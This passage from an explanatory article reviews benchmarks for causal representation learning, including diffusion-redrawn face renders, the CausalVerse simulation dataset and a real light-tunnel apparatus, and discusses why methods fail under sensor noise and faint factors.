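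They also measured how consistently the code moves when one factor changes. If changing the hair from blue to red always moves the code in the same direction, the cosine similarity between any two such movements is 1. The similarity was very high on the renders and noticeably lower on all the diffusion images, so renders can make a code look more regular than it is on realistic pictures.

Some of that drop may come from the generator. A renderer can change hair colour and nothing else, but the generator may also alter the face or the background slightly. Suppose the change of hair colour moves every code by the same vector v, and the unintended changes add a random movement of the same length in an unrelated direction. The expected similarity between two movements is then |v|²/(2|v|²), or 0.5, even though the encoder represents hair colour perfectly consistently.

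The labels on the redrawn images are therefore less certain than those on the renders. Repasky and colleagues judged by eye that the fully controlled images follow their factors, and they acknowledge that one factor could still influence another imperceptibly. Their human raters scored realism but not whether hair colour or age matched the label. Control also weakened when they replaced the detailed 3D models with crude ones. The depth and surface maps then produced visible flaws, and relaxing the maps to remove the flaws gave the generator more freedom to depart from the factors.

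A test on real photographs gives indirect evidence that redrawing preserves at least the outlines. The researchers trained networks to mark regions such as hair, eyes and lips, using the outlines from the renders as labels, and tested them on photographs of celebrities. The networks trained on redrawn images were more accurate than those trained on the plain renders at all three levels of data augmentation. If redrawing had often moved a hairline or a mouth, the labels would have been wrong and training would probably have suffered.

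### Simulated people, physics, robots and traffic

*CausalVerse* keeps the renderer but makes the scenes more complicated. It has 24 scenes in four domains:

- four scenes of people in furnished rooms
- ten of physical processes, such as a cylinder compressing a spring
- five of robots handling objects
- five of road traffic

Each scene has between 3 and 129 variables, and the dataset includes their values and the causal graph that connects them. Users can also change the simulation, for example to add interventions. There are about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos. The abstract gives a total of 3 million video frames, but the main text gives 300 million. The larger figure would require an average of about 67 frames per second even if every video lasted the maximum 32 seconds.

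The researchers tested existing methods on three of the physics scenes. Sufficient Change uses labels that group the images and looks for factors whose distribution changes between groups. Mechanism Sparsity favours factors with few causal links between them. Multiview is the content-and-style method of von Kügelgen and colleagues. The table gives averages over the three scenes.

| Method | MCC | R² |
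|---|---|---|
| encoder trained on the true factors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods recovered most of the information, but none put each factor in its own dimension. The theory behind contrastive learning and Multiview predicts this, since it guarantees only that they recover blocks of factors. The R² scores would be easier to judge next to scores from raw pixels or an untrained network.

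In theory, Sufficient Change recovers separate factors, but the default scenes do not meet its conditions. It needs 2n + 1 groups of images, where n is the number of factors that change between groups. The scenes provide four, enough for only one such factor. When the researchers generated 40,040 new images of the spring with enough groups, the method's MCC clearly improved. With wrong group labels on the scenes of people, its R² fell to −6.77. Its MCC of 0.58 therefore reflects the mismatch between the method and the data, and we can learn little from it about realistic images themselves.

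The physical simulations draw some variables at random and compute the rest from physical laws, so they also break the common assumption that almost every combination of values is possible. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues requires that assumption.

Five methods for video did worse. On one scene of falling objects and one of a robot, their MCC was between 0.17 and 0.25 and their R² between 0.49 and 0.65. In the scenes of people, even the encoder trained on the true factors averaged an R² of 0.65. Either the images do not fully determine factors such as body shape under clothing, or the network was too weak to recover them. The experiment does not show which.

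All these methods used the same VAE architecture. In May 2026, an overlapping group used the dataset again in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, combining the same kinds of causal constraint with different training tasks: rebuilding the image, contrastive learning and predicting hidden parts. How much a constraint helped depended strongly on the task. The scores in the table therefore reflect both the constraint and the training task, and the methods might rank differently with another task.

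### A light tunnel with five known inputs

CausalVerse has no sensor noise, which its makers list as a limitation. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, by Gamella, Bing and Runge, tested methods with a real camera. Their apparatus is a light tunnel, a closed chamber with a coloured light at one end. The light passes through two rotating polarizers (filters that let through light vibrating in one direction) to a camera. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two polarizers. A computer sets all five, and sensors along the tunnel measure light intensity, electric current and the polarizer angles.

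The physics is simple. Pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the LED settings until the camera overexposes. The polarizers scale the light by cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles, and change its colour slightly when they are nearly at right angles. A small neural network can imitate the images convincingly. The researchers argue that a method meant for many real situations should work here, and that failure would be a bad sign for harder cases, though success would prove little about them.

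They chose one method from each of three families and generated the factors to fit each method's assumptions, so that only how the images and sensor readings were produced could violate them. They then repeated the experiments with a deterministic simulator. The table shows results for two of the methods, averaged over five runs. The contrastive method comes from *Learning Linear Causal Representations* and uses images from interventions on each factor.

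| Method and score | Best possible | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| contrastive method, MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| contrastive method, errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS-VAE, diag | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS-VAE, sep | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

Only the contrastive method failed because of the real images. The factors were still visible in those images, since a small network trained on 5,000 labelled examples predicted the factors with an R² of 0.976. Of the 54 combinations of training settings tried, the best had an average score of 0.36.

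### Noise that the theory leaves out

Gamella and colleagues trace this failure to noise. The tunnel's light flickers 2,000 times a second, and this flicker interacts with the camera, which also adds noise of its own. The same five inputs therefore give a slightly different image each time, while the contrastive method assumes that the factors determine the image exactly. Its theory can be extended to additive noise, but in the tunnel the strength of the noise depends on the polarizer angles. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes it hard to detect the shifts in the code that the method needs to identify interventions.

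Theorems for such images have to treat noise separately, because no smooth encoder could recover all the factors if noise were counted among them. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 colour values, each with its own sensor noise. Together with the five inputs, that makes at least 12,293 factors, more than there are numbers in the image.

The comparison with the simulator does not completely isolate the effect of noise, because the simulator also smooths away fine details, such as reflections from the polarizer frames. Adding measured noise to the simulated images would be a cleaner test.

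### Angles that barely show

The method from the multi-view family, introduced in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, is designed to find factors that two kinds of data share. When it paired the images with the current and light sensors, which depend only on the LEDs, it recovered the colours fairly well. With the main experiment's settings, the R² scores in the search over settings were 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue. When it paired the images with one polarizer's sensor, the shared factor was that polarizer's angle, and the R² score was only 0.38 for either polarizer. The simulator's images gave similar results.

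The theory would lead one to expect the opposite. Different LED settings can give nearly the same current and light readings, which violates the invertibility assumption, yet the colours were recovered. The angle sensors satisfy the assumption almost perfectly. According to the researchers, the encoders for those sensors learned the angles, but the image encoder did not.

The formula for the polarizers suggests why. Polarizers at 10° and 40° let through cos² 30°, or 75%, of the light, and so do polarizers at 20° and 50°. The overall brightness of the image depends only on the difference between the angles, so the separate angles must show in smaller effects, such as reflections from the frames. The images do contain this information, because the same image encoder reached an R² of 0.993 when trained on the true angles. Training without labels can therefore miss a factor that shows only faintly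 in the images, even if the image process is invertible in principle.

CITRIS-VAE also did as badly on the simulator as on the real tunnel, although the same version had scored 0.96 on diag for the teapot sequences. Its theory allows for noise, so noise is not an obvious explanation. Blurry reconstructions, which had kept it from recovering the rotation angles in the scenes with seven shapes, might also explain why it lost the polarizer angles. But they cannot explain the whole failure, because a code that recovered only the three colours would score 0.6 on diag, and CITRIS-VAE scored about 0.1. Longer training, a different code size and a fixed assignment of code dimensions to factors did not help.

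For two of the three methods, the light tunnel revealed a weakness that does not depend on a real camera. Rendered teapots look more complicated than the tunnel's images, but their factors change many pixels in distinct ways, so a process with simple physics is not necessarily easier for an encoder to invert.

### Replies and later uses

The developers of the contrastive and multi-view methods helped Gamella and colleagues run the code. After discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multi-view method, and his colleagues, Gamella and colleagues revised the paper to clarify when the tunnel's outputs determine its inputs and to correct a statement about R². They no longer expect R² to be near zero for unshared factors, because the tunnel's factors are correlated. For instance, in the run that paired the images with the current and light sensors, one polarizer angle scored 0.64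 although those sensors do not depend on it.

Three months after the tunnel paper first appeared, Yao and colleagues, a group that includes two developers of the multi-view method, published T-MEX. T-MEX holds the other factors fixed, so it could show whether that 0.64 comes from the correlation with the colours or from information about the angle that the encoder should have discarded.

Later work has mostly used the tunnel for other questions. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) fits linear probes to CLIP's codes for tunnel images to study prediction when conditions change. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts how the red LED affects a light sensor when the polarizer angles are hidden. It uses the simulator to choose which experiments should supply the data, then evaluates that choice on real measurements. As with MPI3D, the simulation guides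 a decision about real data but does not have to replace that data.

### When nobody can list the factors

MPI3D and the light tunnel have known factors because people built the scenes. Even in a simulation, the list of factors depends on people's choices. BLURD has two age settings, 30 and 70, and people wrote the causal graphs in CausalVerse by hand. For photographs without a list of known factors, researchers can test the learned representation on a task such as classification, but, as *CausalVerse* points out, a good result may come from cues that merely correlate with the factors.

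Yao and colleagues have a narrower goal. They ask whether a code can replace particular factors in a particular causal calculation, so the code need not recover every factor behind the image. Suppose doctors want to estimate a drug's average effect. Sicker patients receive it more often, so the doctors must compare patients whose disease is equally severe, and the severity shows only in medical scans. A code that gives the cube of severity would work as well as severity itself, because patients with equal cubes have equal severity. If the doctors had to adjust for two such factors, the code could even mix them, as long as the mixture was invertible.

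The same distortion would make the calculation wrong if the code replaced the outcome. If a drug raises a patient's health score from 2 to 3, the score rises by 1, but its cube rises by 19, from 8 to 27. A guarantee of recovery up to any invertible function is therefore too weak for outcomes, and the doctors would need to measure them directly.

Choosing a few factors in this way also makes testing less work, since only those factors need known values. But someone still has to measure them independently for some of the patients. If the doctors overlook another cause of both treatment and recovery, such as the patient's age, they can't tell from a perfect score for severity.
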